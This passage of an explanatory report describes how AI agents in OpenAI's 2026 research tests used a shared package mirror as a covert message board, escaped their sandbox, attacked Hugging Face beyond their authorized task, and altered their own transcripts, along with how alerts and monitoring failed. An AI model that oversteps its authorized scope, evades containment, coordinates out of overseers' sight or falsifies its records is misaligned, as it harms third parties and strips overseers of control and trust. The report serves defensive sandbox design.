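| Package mirror | To install libraries | An altered package, or text in any name or record that the mirror saves |
| Build cache | To avoid compiling the same code again | A wrong or harmful build result |
| Artefact store, a server for finished programs and results | To save and fetch output | A file that another agent runs or opens |
| Logs | To find out why something failed | Secrets, or text that works as a prompt injection |
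| Shared credential | To sign in to a service | Anything the account can save |

When agents share a credential, a service treats them all as the same user. Each agent can change what the others have saved there, and no one can tell from the service's records which agent did what. Revoking the credential to cut off one agent also cuts off the others.

A service described as "read-only" can also let agents communicate. For example, a package mirror might block uploads but record the name of every package requested. If agents can choose those names and list them, they can exchange text. The researcher's group could test for this by having a script in one sandbox try to save a random word through each service, while a script in another sandbox looks for it.

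Once the group finds such a channel, it can give each agent its own area of the service, with its own credential, and delete the area when the run ends. Or it can fill a mirror in advance and attach a read-only copy. Results that agents need to share can go through a pull request, where a person or an automated test checks them first.

### How OpenAI's agents found one another

In 2026, OpenAI gave each agent in its research tests a separate container with no direct internet connection. The agents installed software through a package mirror that OpenAI ran on its own copy of Artifactory, and many of them signed in with the same credential.

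The two main accounts of what followed are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, mostly on the events of 7 to 13 July.

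| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the mirror asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the mirror, partly with the help of such notes |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the mirror |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity, but the run continues |
| 4–6 July | The mirror fails under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI finds the break-in and rebuilds it |
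| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about a different attack leads OpenAI to investigate |

In the first note, an agent asked for the missing protein database file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own. They didn't need to break into the mirror, because the shared credential already allowed them to leave notes there.

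The July agents were working on ExploitGym, the test in which 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved. In each task, a model must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve through the intended weakness. That is more than the 198 unsolved tasks, but both figures can be right if models solved some of the "impossible" tasks in a way the creators hadn't intended.

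Agents with impossible tasks tended to search their surroundings for another way to pass. The package mirror was one of the few things they could reach, and its users could see one another's activity. Any agent with permission to install a package could also leave a message there. Six hours after the main message board began on 8 July, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the total was at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the board. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

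### What the message board made possible

Time limits and disposable containers normally prevent an agent from building on a long project, but agents used the message board to get around both. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more time left. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

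Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that others would learn from the result. Limiting each agent's budget does little to restrain a group that divides the work this way.

The board also made agents' messages seem to carry authority they didn't have. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and the investigators suggest that agents may have taken assignments on the board as instructions. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but no agent on the board had the right to approve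 an attack.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. A few held back, but of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they thought the scorer would read their logs and reject an answer found by cheating. OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

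That mistaken belief led agents to tamper with their own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain commands or results that differ from what ran. The alterations investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI found that its graders' and monitors' logs stayed intact, which is hard to reconcile with this tampering unless the two accounts refer to different logs. A team that relies on logs to investigate its agents should record them outside any machine the agents could take over.

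The counts are somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and they warn that these agents made errors. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The main totals come from a copy of the board itself, so they are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motive.

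### Why the alerts did not stop the run

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the mirror as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This was two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and a month after another OpenAI team had noticed the board and forbidden internet access. Yet OpenAI writes that when the mirror failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

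After the failure, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the mirror's vulnerable functions and rebuilt the mirror, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight (UTC), agents were on the internet again through another route, and later that day they found a new way to leave messages.

The research model retained what it had learned before the board was erased. OpenAI had trained it partly while the earlier board and internet access existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. A group that trains its own models should therefore repair a faulty environment and also check what the models learned in it.

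Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders connected those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

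By then, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. They had gone from access to one machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

### The assumption that failed at each layer

| Layer | What the design assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separate containers | Agents in different containers can't work together | They communicated through the mirror without leaving their containers |
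| Package mirror | It only supplies packages | Agents stored messages in it and used unknown flaws to send requests through it |
| Shared credential | A low-level credential is safe to give to many jobs | It let agents post notes, and a flaw let them turn it into administrator access |
| Blocked internet | A job with no direct connection has no connection | The mirror had a connection, and the agents used it |
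| Host machine | The agent can't control the machine that runs its container | Agents took control of it, on one occasion through a publicly known kernel flaw |
| Monitoring | An alert leads someone to stop a dangerous run | Responders saw the activity on 27 June and let the run continue |

As the table shows, adding more containers wouldn't have helped, because the message board worked even when every container worked as designed. Putting each agent in a microVM wouldn't have removed the board either. A stronger boundary would have mattered later, when agents attacked the machines they ran on.

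On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache, and used them to regain administrator rights. In a separate attempt, an agent replaced a trusted container image in the cache with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the replacement, but another agent's container could have picked it up without the two agents exchanging messages.

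### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and required every job in the affected research environment to run in a microVM. It initially blocked all outbound traffic from those jobs. It also cut off their access to the mirror, which it later removed from the environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

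The longer-term design puts one set of network limits at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. High-risk jobs can't reach the internet, even through another service. The only exception is a cached copy of the web, which some of them need. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these jobs can still use.

OpenAI's new monitors read agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

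That claim is plausible, but an earlier alert alone might have changed little, since the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach. The new rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because continuing a run now requires evidence that it isn't dangerous. On 27 June, someone had to decide that the run was dangerous before it could be stopped. OpenAI is also building a system that ends tests automatically when nobody answers, though an automatic stop failed in the September incident described earlier.

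A small research group can't copy all of this, and its agents might be unable to work without its package mirror. But the group can apply the same principle by giving each agent its own credential and a fixed set of packages. It can also decide in advance to stop the run at any sign that agents are exchanging messages outside an approved tool.

### OpenAI's test of its production set-up

The agents in the July tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking and used only a simple system prompt. After the incident, it built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that using the production harness and system prompt could reduce that rate more than 100-fold.

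This suggests that someone using Codex for ordinary work faces a much lower risk than the July figures imply. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't publish the rates or the number of runs. Its report names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result can't show which one mattered. "Could fall" may also describe the best result rather than the average.

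Even a hundredfold reduction can leave several attackers in a large run. It would have left seven of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. Seven agents might not have managed the same attack, since they would have had far less help. But a single agent found the first working method against Hugging Face, and hundreds of others joined in once the method had spread on the board. Cutting the rate for each agent therefore works best when the agents also can't share what they find.

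OpenAI also ran Auto-review, its second-model check, on records of the attack. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This is encouraging, but the agents in those records weren't being blocked, so they didn't have to look for a way around the reviewer.

### A badly built sandbox or a new level of capability?

The incident supports two readings. The first is that OpenAI built a weak sandbox and ignored the warnings. It gave many agents the same credential and a service that could reach the internet, left a publicly known kernel flaw unfixed, and restarted the tests a day after rebuilding the mirror. It had also switched off safeguards, set tasks that may have had no solution, and used a model whose training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that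 basics such as limited permissions and separation remain vital.

The second incident was, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the first publicly known attack of its kind that an autonomous AI system designed and carried out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it "an unprecedented event" in a post quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

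OpenAI's presentation of the second reading warrants some caution, because a company that sells AI models can benefit from a story about how powerful they are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", but he didn't dispute that the attack had happened.

The record supports both readings, for different parts of the incident. Poor design explains how the agents met, why they could keep working together for days, and why nobody stopped them in June. It doesn't explain how they found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used product, or how they broke into Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI hadn't built. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long time, but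 they say this is hard to confirm without further experiments.

The shared mirror helped turn many separate agents into a more capable group, so the sandbox and the agents' capability are difficult to separate. The same weakness would have mattered less with earlier models. In the public contest described earlier, OpenAI's older models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so they would have had little use for a message board. With models that keep trying, a team has to treat anything that two agents can both write to and read as a connection between them, whatever its intended purpose.
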